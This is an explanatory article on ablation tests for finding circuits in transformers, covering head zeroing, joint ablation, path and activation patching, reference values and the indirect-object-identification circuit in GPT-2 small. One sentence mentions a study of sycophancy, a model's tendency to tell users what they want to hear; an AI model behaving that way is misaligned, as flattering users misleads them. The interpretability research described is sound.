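# Standard ablation tests for finding circuits in transformers: single-head zeroing, pair and triplet ablation, path patching and layer-wise activation patching

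## Heads, circuits and the idea of removing parts

In an ablation test, researchers remove or overwrite one part of a neural network's internal activity and measure how much the network's output changes. These tests are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs and which of its parts perform them. In a language model, researchers usually want to find the small share of components that perform one particular task. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares ablation to a knockout experiment in biology, where geneticists remove a gene and infer its function from what changes in the organism.

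### What a head adds to the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has twelve layers and uses vectors with 768 entries.

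Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and carries whatever earlier layers pass to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

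Because the final vector is a sum, removing one term is an obvious experiment. But removing an early term does more than subtract it from the sum, because later components also read the residual stream and their outputs change too.

The terms that matter most here come from attention heads. Each attention layer of GPT-2 small has twelve heads running in parallel, which makes 144 in the whole model. At each token position a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and from every earlier one. The better the match, the more the head "attends" to that position. The head then averages a further set of vectors, the values, with the attention as weights. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the attention that position i pays to position j, the head's result at position i is

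rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where W_V is the matrix that produces the values. Queries and keys decide where the information comes from, and the value side decides what the head carries over.

The result has only 64 entries in GPT-2 small, so the model still has to expand it before adding it to a stream of 768. The output projection, W_O, does this. Standard code lines up the results of all twelve heads in one long vector and multiplies that vector by W_O once. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut W_O into blocks, one for each head, and get the same answer:

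W_O [r¹, r², …, r¹²] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O¹² r¹²

So each head does have a contribution of its own. But every single number that leaves the projection is a mixture of all twelve.

A two-head example shows the difference between zeroing before and after the output projection W_O. Suppose the heads' results are the single numbers 2 and 3, and W_O has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The output is (5, −1), to which the first head contributes (2, 2) and the second (3, −3). Setting the first head's 2 to zero before the projection leaves (3, −3), the second head's contribution. Setting the first output number to zero after the projection leaves (0, −1), which doesn't match the result of removing either head.

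The mistake is easy to make in code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found it while auditing an existing implementation and compared the two versions on GPT-2 small with a simple copying task. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated across the 144 heads (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Removing a head therefore means overwriting its result before W_O or, equivalently, dropping its term from the sum.

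### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in the computation, such as heads, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. To test a proposed circuit, they knock out everything outside it and check whether the circuit alone can still do the task.

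More recent authors are more cautious. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and adds that the circuit found depends on the search method. The researchers ran an automated search repeatedly on one copying task in five Pythia models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, but a circuit found with one kind of word mostly worked on the others too. "The circuit" for a task is therefore shorthand for what may be one of several subgraphs that would have passed the same test.

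### Overwriting activations

An activation is a component's output on a particular input. Ablation replaces it with a reference value, which can be zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over a dataset (mean ablation) or its output on another input (resample ablation).

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as a kind of ablation and also calls it "resample ablation", but notes that "patching" suggests editing a value and "ablation" suggests deleting it.

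Patching needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour under study, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt is a matched version with a different answer, such as one where Mary gives the drink and the right completion is "John". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then runs it a third time with one activation swapped. In noising, the experimenter puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the model needs the activation that was replaced. In denoising, the experimenter puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

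The effect of an ablation is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. In an invented example, the model gives the right answer, "Mary", a logit of 15.0 on the clean prompt and the wrong answer, "John", 11.5. The logit difference is 3.5, and since probabilities grow exponentially with logits, "Mary" is about 33 times as likely as "John". Zeroing head i changes the logits to 14.2 and 11.9, so the difference falls to 2.3 and the ratio to about 10. The damage from removing the head, written D(i), is 3.5 − 2.3 = 1.2. "Mary" still wins, so a count of right answers would not have changed. If the ablation had lowered both logits by 2, the damage would have been zero, which is the desired result for a head that makes names in general more likely without affecting which name the model picks.

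Patching can be measured on the same scale, "Mary" minus "John". If the clean run scores 3.5 and the corrupted run scores −3.5, the gap between them is 7 points. Noising a head might lower the clean run's score by 0.7 to 2.8, a change of one tenth of the gap. Denoising the same head might raise the corrupted run's score by 2.1 to −1.4, a change of three tenths. The effects can differ because every other component in the noising run still starts from clean input, and some of them may carry the answer without this head. In the denoising run, the other components start from corrupted input, so they don't provide this backup.

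### The running example: indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the task Wang and colleagues chose. Each prompt introduces two names and repeats one as the giver, and the model has to produce the other. They built their prompts from 15 templates and a list of 100 names. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference varies slightly with the prompts. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), with 16 names and its own selection of places and objects, measured 3.73 on the same model.

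One simple way to solve the task is to find all the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that a set of 26 heads implements roughly this procedure, and sorted the heads into seven roles. The labels below give the layer and then the head within it, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Role | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
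|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token just before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", using the previous-token heads' record, and signal the repetition by this other route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
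| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend as name movers do, but push the attended name's score down |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone, then take over part of their work |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. The negative name movers look odd in a circuit meant to get the answer right. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the model's confidence in its predictions, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily, but they did not test this.

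The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that affect the logits directly and then for the heads that affect those heads. They checked each group's behaviour separately. For the name movers, they computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

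Wang and colleagues used patching to test whether the S-inhibition heads pass on which name occurred twice or where in the sentence it first appeared. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. When the names were random but their positions stayed the same, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the name stayed the same but the position signal was reversed, it fell to −0.99, meaning that the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The position signal therefore had a larger effect than the name.

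Knocking out every head outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The study covered only heads and left the MLPs in place for this test. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer took the logit difference to −1.1. A harder test removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the resulting logit differences. These stayed close for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the full model's entire logit difference. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score but did worse than the larger circuit when random sets or whole classes were removed. A high score when the circuit runs alone is therefore weak evidence that the list of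 heads is complete.

GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and the IOI circuit is now mainly a common reference point. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, call it a landmark but left it out of their benchmark for AI agents that explain circuits, because an agent might remember the published roles instead of working them out.

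Later checks support the broad order of the chain. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examined all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. In every pair, removing either head reduced the other's effect, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on what the earlier heads send them. It is more doubtful that the circuit is the same for every prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which circuits traced for individual IOI prompts fell into several families.

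### Four tests, and no common standard

Four kinds of experiment come up again and again in this literature.

- Single-head zeroing sets one head's contribution to zero, for each head in turn, and asks how much worse the model does without it.
- Pair and triplet ablation removes two or three heads together and asks whether the joint damage differs from what the smaller removals predict.
- Path patching lets a change in one component reach the output only through chosen receivers, and asks which route an effect takes.
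- Layer-wise activation patching swaps the residual stream or a whole layer's output between two runs, one layer at a time, and asks at what depth the information that decides the answer is present.

These tests have separate origins. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace single-head zeroing to a 2019 paper by Michel, Levy and Neubig, who tested the heads of BERT, an earlier language model, one at a time. Path patching comes from the IOI paper. Bayat Makou and colleagues credit activation patching to Vig and colleagues (2020) and Meng and colleagues (2022). Joint removal tends to appear as part of larger studies. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), for example, removes heads singly, in pairs and in groups of six and ten to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

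No agreed standard combines exactly these four tests. Researchers choose their own set, and they can use the same name for different measurements. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a small transformer that classifies particle collisions, combines single-head zeroing with what it calls path patching. It uses that name for two quantities. The first is the effect of copying a head's clean activation into a corrupted run, which most of the literature would call plain activation patching. The second follows a route between two heads but measures how much the receiving head's output changes, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the change in the logit difference. The path patching numbers from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

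*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that anyone evaluating a circuit by ablation has to make:

1. how finely to divide the model into parts
2. which type of component to ablate
3. which value to put in its place
4. at which token positions
5. whether to destroy the signal or restore it
6. whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

Several groups are trying to standardize these choices with a set of tests that runs the same way on every model and task. For now, a reported "effect of head 9.9" is well defined only if the choices behind it are stated.

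## What zeroing a single head measures

Single-head zeroing is the simplest of the four tests and often the first one that researchers run. They set one attention head's result to zero at every token position and see how much worse the model does at the task. In GPT-2 small, a full sweep goes like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a metric, such as the logit difference, and record the intact model's average score.
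2. Pick a head. Run the model again on the same prompts, overwriting that head's 64 numbers with zeros just before the output projection W_O. Leave the other eleven heads in the layer alone.
3. Let the rest of the model compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
4. Subtract the new average score from the intact model's score. The result is the damage.
5. Restore the head and repeat with the next one, until all 144 heads have a value.

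If m(x) is the intact model's score on prompt x, and m(x | rᵢ = 0) is its score with the result of head i set to zero, then over N prompts the damage is

D(i) = (1/N) Σₓ [m(x) − m(x | rᵢ = 0)]

A positive value means that the model does worse without the head, and a negative value means that it does better.

The sweep takes little compute. Huang ran a whole experiment on GPT-2 small, with two tasks, in about 200 seconds on an Apple M5 processor without a GPU. Larger models have more heads, but still a manageable number. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) studies three models of about three billion parameters, which have 576 or 672 heads each.

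The choice of metric changes what counts as damage. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies the test to sequences that contain a random pattern A B C and then repeat A B, so the correct next token is C. It scores each head by the drop in the logit of C alone, so a head that raises every logit equally would count as helpful. Using the logit difference avoids this problem.

### Total effect and direct contribution

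In causal inference, D(i) is called a total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses this term for the change in the output after overwriting a component and letting the effects spread through everything downstream. Zeroing a head removes its contribution from the final sum. It also changes the input to later heads and MLPs, which changes what they compute, and the normalisation step before the logits rescales what is left.

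A head's direct contribution covers only its own term in the sum. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, compute it as

Δ = W_U f / RMS

where f is the head's output after W_O, W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, and RMS is the number by which the last normalisation step divides the stream. This requires no ablation, and a single run gives the value for every head at once.

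Zeroing a head that adds little directly to the logit difference can do more damage than zeroing one that adds a lot. Suppose head A adds only 0.2 directly, but a later head depends on it and contributes 0.4 instead of 2.0 when A is zeroed. Zeroing A then lowers the logit difference by 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8. Suppose head B adds 1.5 directly, but another head's contribution rises from 0.1 to 1.2 when B is zeroed. Zeroing B then lowers the logit difference by only 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4.

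Real models contain both cases. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, answers multiple-choice questions, and selected the 45 heads and MLPs with the largest direct effects. The total effects of these components, measured by resample ablation, only loosely matched their direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect that was mostly indirect, because it carries information from the text of the correct answer to the final position, where later heads use it to find the right letter.

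McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. Later layers changed what they did and partly made up for the loss. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a component also deprives later components of its output. These experiments removed whole layers, again by resample ablation, so they don't give a figure for single heads.

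Removing heads that directly add a lot to the logit of the right answer can do almost no damage. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) examines how models find a fact planted in a long text. Some heads contribute strongly this way but draw mostly on parts of the text other than the planted fact. Mean-ablating these heads left performance close to the baseline, as did ablating random heads. Ablating the same number of heads that draw on the planted fact made performance fall steeply, to nearly zero in most models with 50 removed.

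Direct and total effect sometimes agree, but a researcher has to measure both to find out. *Successor Heads* (2023) breaks down what one kind of head does across different texts. The head's main behaviour is to move from one item in a sequence to the next, as from Monday to Tuesday. With resample ablation, this behaviour's share was 33% by direct effect and 30% by total effect.

### Freezing the attention patterns

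*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses a version of zeroing, called pattern-preserving ablation, that lies between these two measures. The researchers first run the intact model and save every head's attention pattern. They then run it again with one head's result set to zero and force every other head to use its saved pattern. Later heads still attend to the same positions, but the vectors they carry over from those positions can change.

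Zeroing a single head is appealing because its effect is mathematically simple in a transformer without MLPs. If the attention patterns are fixed, each head is a linear function of its input, and the logits are a sum of terms, apart from the final rescaling. Zeroing a head subtracts every term that contains it, so the resulting damage is close to that head's share of the sum. This doesn't carry over to ordinary language models, because their MLPs are not linear.

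Pattern-preserving ablation, however, leaves out any effect a head has on where later heads attend. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. A pattern-preserving ablation would keep the name movers attending to "Mary" and so hide most of what the S-inhibition heads do. Ordinary zeroing includes that effect. Anyone reporting that a head "was ablated" therefore needs to say whether the attention patterns were free to change.

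### The first head-removal studies

Researchers first removed heads to find out how many a model needs. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed one head at a time in BERT and an English–French translation model by multiplying the head's output by 0. In the translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads significantly changed translation quality when removed, and removing four of those improved it.

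Michel and colleagues described the other heads as redundant "given the rest of the model", meaning that most heads could be removed individually as long as the others remained. When they removed heads cumulatively, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without a noticeable drop in performance, but performance fell sharply when they removed more.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads. They put an adjustable gate on each head before W_O, added a penalty for every open gate, and trained the encoder further while the gates closed. On English–Russian translation, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads this way lowered BLEU, a standard translation score, by only 0.15 points. The remaining heads could adapt during this training, and some that used to track neighbouring words began to track grammatical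 relations as well. The experiment therefore shows how few heads a retrained encoder can work with, whereas zeroing tests what the existing model uses.

### Huang's audit

In a 2026 audit, Huang examined when the damage from zeroing supports a causal claim. The audit began with the coding mistake described earlier, zeroing after W_O instead of before it. The mistake distorted the results just as badly in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads. The correct and incorrect effects there had a correlation of 0.001, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Huang's code now checks before each run that the intervention zeroes only the chosen slice and that the original output returns once the intervention is switched off.

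With the corrected method, Huang tested GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt gives four common words and then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. For comparison, Huang also tested the model on adding two numbers between 1 and 20. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the sums.

Accuracy is a poor measure of damage when the model scores near 0% or near 100%. A score of 0% can't fall any further. Near 100%, accuracy falls only when the damage is large enough to make a different token the most likely. If zeroing a head cuts the probability of the right word from 0.90 to 0.55, that word is still the most likely and accuracy stays the same. The IOI task has the same problem, since GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

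Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, measured in nats. The average was −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.0006. The score can fall further from either average.

Huang computed the damage for all 144 heads on half of the copying prompts, chose the five heads with the largest damage, and measured them again on the other half. The ranking changed little between the halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Huang then compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer.

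| Average in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per head, five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Damage per head, random sets | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Damage per head, sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Damage to copying minus damage to arithmetic, five chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |

A damage of 0.412 nats means zeroing one of these heads typically cut the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the random or layer-matched sets did as much damage (p = 0.001), so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

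Whether the effect is specific to copying is much less clear. On GPT-2 small, copying lost only 0.139 nats more than arithmetic, which implies that arithmetic lost about 0.27 nats. About 8% of the random sets showed a gap at least as large (p = 0.078). In one larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the gap was clear (p = 0.001).

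Arithmetic is also a weak comparison because the model can't do it. Losing 0.27 nats lowers the probability of the right sum from about 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 2,200, which is hard to interpret. A second task that GPT-2 small performs well would have been more informative. Huang concludes only that removing the five heads has an effect beyond that of matched controls, and makes no claim about what the heads compute. The study used a single split of the prompts and two models from the same family.

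### Large damage without a role in the task

Zeroing a head can cause large damage even if the head doesn't perform the task. Huang's GPT-2 result suggests one reason, which is that the same heads may matter for many kinds of text. The damage can also be large when the head carries no information about the answer.

Zeroing a head can stop a neuron from distinguishing two cases even if the head has no information about which case applies. For example, an MLP neuron might output zero unless its input exceeds 3, and otherwise output the excess. One head adds 3 to the input on every prompt, and another component adds 2 if "Mary" is the right answer and 0 if it isn't. The neuron then outputs 2 or 0, which distinguishes the two cases. With the head zeroed, the input is 2 or 0, both below the threshold, so the neuron outputs 0 every time.

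*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* raises this possibility for models with MLPs, where removing a head may break neurons by shifting their usual input. Wang and colleagues similarly objected to zero as an arbitrary value, and found that zeroing gave noisy results on the IOI task. Replacing the head's output with its average would leave the neuron in the example working, which is one reason to use mean ablation instead.

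Even when a head carries relevant information, the damage from zeroing it doesn't show at which step the head acts. In the IOI circuit, a previous-token head records which word came before "went", and a name mover writes "Mary" to the output. Both could score highly in a sweep. Other tests, such as path patching, can distinguish the head that produces the answer from the one that supplies an early input.

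### Little damage from heads that matter

A head can be relevant even if zeroing it causes no measurable damage. Suppose two heads both signal that "John" occurs twice, and a later head needs only one of the signals. The later head loses the information only if both are zeroed, so zeroing either one alone causes no damage.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) contains a less extreme case. It zeroes four heads from the first layer of a trained transformer, one at a time and then together:

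| Heads zeroed | Accuracy on the test task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| 0.3 | 0.831 |
| 0.6 | 0.807 |
| 0.14 | 0.772 |
| 0.15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads from the same layer | 0.847 |

The drops from zeroing each of the four heads alone add up to 0.366, but zeroing them together causes a drop of 0.692. The single-head results therefore understate the group's effect. They also leave it unclear whether head 0.3 contributes, since zeroing it alone caused a drop of only 0.012, the same as zeroing a random set from that layer. Head 0.3 may be a useful part of the group, or the other three may account for the whole drop. Distinguishing these would require zeroing the other three and checking whether zeroing 0.3 as well makes the drop larger.

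The normalisation before the logits may also mask a head's importance if another head does something similar, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out. Suppose each of two heads writes 2 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream contributes 1 in a perpendicular direction. The stream's length is √(4² + 1²) = 4.12, so the normalised component in the answer's direction is 4/4.12 = 0.97. With one head zeroed, the length is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 and the component is 2/2.24 = 0.89. Zeroing the head removes half of the signal but lowers the normalised value by only 8%.

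Averaging over prompts can also produce a null result. If removing a head lowers the logit difference by 1.5 on half of the prompts and raises it by 1.5 on the other half, D(i) is zero even though the head affects every answer. Michel and colleagues met this problem when they designed a faster, gradient-based importance score. They found it crucial to take the absolute value for each example before averaging, because positive and negative effects would otherwise cancel. A researcher who zeroes heads can detect this cancellation by checking the spread of the damage as well as its mean.

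Other null results occur because backup heads take over after the ablation, because accuracy is already at its floor or ceiling, or because the prompts don't involve the head's function. A small drop in performance shows that this model can do without the head on these prompts, as measured by the chosen metric, when its other parts are free to respond.

### Better scores after removing a useful head

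A head with negative damage may be harmful on one narrow task but still help the model on other text. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the correct name's score, and Wang and colleagues found that disrupting their direct effect raised the logit difference. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it lowers the model's overall prediction error there.

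When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample fitted this pattern. In the IOI task, the repeated word that earlier heads predict is the right answer, so suppressing it looks like a fault.

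McDougall and colleagues also write that the head reduces overconfidence, but they report that removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. These statements conflict, so the head's effect on confidence is best treated as unsettled. The lower prediction error on web text doesn't depend on that effect.

Improvements from removing heads are not rare. Nguyen and colleagues zeroed every head in three current models one at a time, kept the ten whose removal helped most on a given task, and tried all pairs and triplets of those ten. They then tested the best set on new examples. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was SmolLM3's in arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some gains were small. SmolLM3's 1.6-point gain in programming amounts to eight problems out of 500.

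Nguyen and colleagues also proved, for a simplified attention model, that successful training can produce such heads. Their model learns two tasks that share an input feature. The ideal weight on that feature is 0 for task A, which doesn't use the feature, and, for example, 2 for task B. The model has no way to distinguish the tasks, so it must use one weight for both. The best compromise is 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each task.

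When training starts from small random values, it concentrates each feature in a single head. With three heads, the head with the shared feature has a 4/9 probability of carrying neither of the two task-specific features. In that case, zeroing the head changes the shared weight from 1 to 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. Someone who tested only task A would call the head harmful, although it is part of the best solution for both tasks together. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains the gains they measured in the language models.

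## What to put in place of a removed activation

Researchers can't simply leave out a head's result, because the output projection W_O needs 64 numbers from every head in GPT-2 small. They have to put something in its place, and the damage they measure depends on what they choose. If v replaces the head's result rᵢ(x), the damage formula for zeroing becomes

D(i) = (1/N) Σₓ [m(x) − m(x | rᵢ = v)]

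Apart from zero, the common choices for v keep part of what the head normally writes, so they measure the loss of something smaller.

### Four reference values

| Ablation | Replacement v | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How does the model do if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean | The average of rᵢ(x′) over prompts x′ in a reference dataset | How does it do if the head writes the same typical vector every time? |
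| Resample | rᵢ(x′) for one other prompt x′ | How does it do if the head writes what belongs to a different prompt? |
| Optimal | The constant c that minimises the average over x of L(M(x with rᵢ = c), M(x)) | How well could it do if the head's result carried no information about the prompt? |

In the last row, M(x) is the intact model's full output, and L is a loss that measures how far the altered output is from it. Li and Janson (2024) introduced this method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. There is no formula for the best constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

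Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output into two parts, which makes the methods easier to compare:

rᵢ(x) = μᵢ + δᵢ(x)

An activation on prompt x can be written as μᵢ + δᵢ(x), where μᵢ is its average across prompts and δᵢ(x) is its deviation from that average on x. Zeroing removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps μᵢ and removes δᵢ(x). Resample ablation keeps μᵢ and replaces δᵢ(x) with the deviation on another prompt.

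The prompts in the average determine which information counts as constant. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry that information. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a noun in one template and a verb in another. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used prompts of different lengths. They averaged separately at each token position, using only the corrupted prompts long enough to reach it.

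In resample ablation, the other prompt can be drawn at random or matched to the original. Li and Janson treat these as different methods and call the matched version counterfactual ablation. A matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement activation can still carry useful information about the original.

How the replacement prompt matches the original also determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the options for an IOI sentence in which John gives Mary some milk. Replacing both names but keeping the pattern shows where the model represents the names. Keeping the first two names but making Mary the giver changes both the correct name and its position, so it traces both. Making a third person the giver removes the repetition, so it picks out components that respond to a repeated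 name. A component that responds only to what the two prompts have in common shows no effect.

### A head that always writes the same vector

An invented example shows how far the results can differ. On every IOI prompt, a head writes the number 8 in one direction of the residual stream, which signals that a name comes next. A later head divides its attention between the correct name and the first token of the prompt. The name's attention score is this 8, and the first token's score is always 4, so the softmax gives the name e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁴) = 98% of the attention. The later head adds 3.5 times this share, or 3.44, to the logit difference.

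Zeroing the first head lowers the name's score from 8 to 0. The name's share of the attention drops to 2% and the logit difference drops to 0.06. Mean ablation over IOI prompts changes nothing, because the mean score on those prompts is also 8.

Averaging over general text gives a different result again. Suppose the head writes 8 where a name comes next and 0 elsewhere, and a name comes next in a quarter of the cases. The mean is then 2, which is too low to keep the later head's attention on the name.

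| Replacement | Value | Damage to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3.37 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 8 | 0 |
| Mean over general text | 2 | 3.02 |
| Resample from IOI prompts | 8 | 0 |
| Resample from general text | 8 or 0 | 2.53 on average |
| Optimal constant for IOI | 8 | 0 |

All of these numbers are correct. The model does depend on the 8, and the head does nothing to distinguish Mary from John. The head is therefore important for explaining how the model recognises that a name should come next, but not for explaining how it then picks the right name.

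### Missing and misleading information

Replacing an activation can also reduce the model's performance by giving later components false information. Suppose a head writes +1 when the first name is the right answer and −1 when the second is. A later head adds 2 to the logit difference if it receives the correct sign, subtracts 2 if it receives the wrong one, and does nothing if it receives 0.

If both cases are equally common, the mean is 0 and mean ablation causes a drop of 2 points. An activation from a matched prompt with the names in the opposite order has the wrong sign every time and causes a drop of 4. An activation from a random prompt has the wrong sign half the time, so the average drop is 2, the same as for mean ablation.

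Mean ablation and random resampling no longer agree when the metric is the log-probability of the right name, calculated as if the two names were the only possible answers. Mean ablation lowers it by 0.57 nats on average. Random resampling lowers it by 1.00, because a confident wrong answer lowers the average far more than a confident right answer raises it.

Li and Janson call these two kinds of harm "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or puts the later layers in a state that never arose in training. They argue that a measure of a component's importance should capture only deletion.

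Optimal ablation provably does the least damage of any method whose replacement value doesn't depend on the prompt, including zero, mean and random resample ablation. The expected loss for any such method is an average of the losses for particular constants, so it can't be lower than the loss for the best constant. Any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing, since the best constant carries no more information about the prompt than the others do. The proof doesn't cover replacement activations taken from matched prompts, because those depend on the original prompt.

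They then compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, for attention heads and MLPs:

| Method | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing the activation did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant, and mean ablation did about three times as much. Zeroing also ranked the components quite differently from matched-prompt ablation, so rescaling the numbers wouldn't make the two methods agree.

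Optimal ablation also has limits. Li and Janson measure damage as distance from the intact model's output, so any change counts as harm. Head 10.7, which lowers the right name's score, could therefore never get a negative value. The constant is fitted to the task, so it can preserve whatever all the prompts have in common, as in the example of the constant 8. Finding the constant requires an optimisation for each component or set of components, while zeroing requires only a run of the model.

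### Known circuits under different choices

The reference value matters even more when researchers test a whole circuit, because they replace everything outside it at once. They usually report the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. For IOI, this is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested three published circuits. The IOI circuit had scored 87% when Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on whole heads. Resample ablation gave lower scores. Replacing individual connections, which is closer to how Wang and colleagues described their circuit, gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right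 name more strongly than the full model did. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. If the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 2 on both, the ratio of the averages is 80%, but the average of the ratios is 125%. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores on the real data when they took the percentage for each prompt before averaging.

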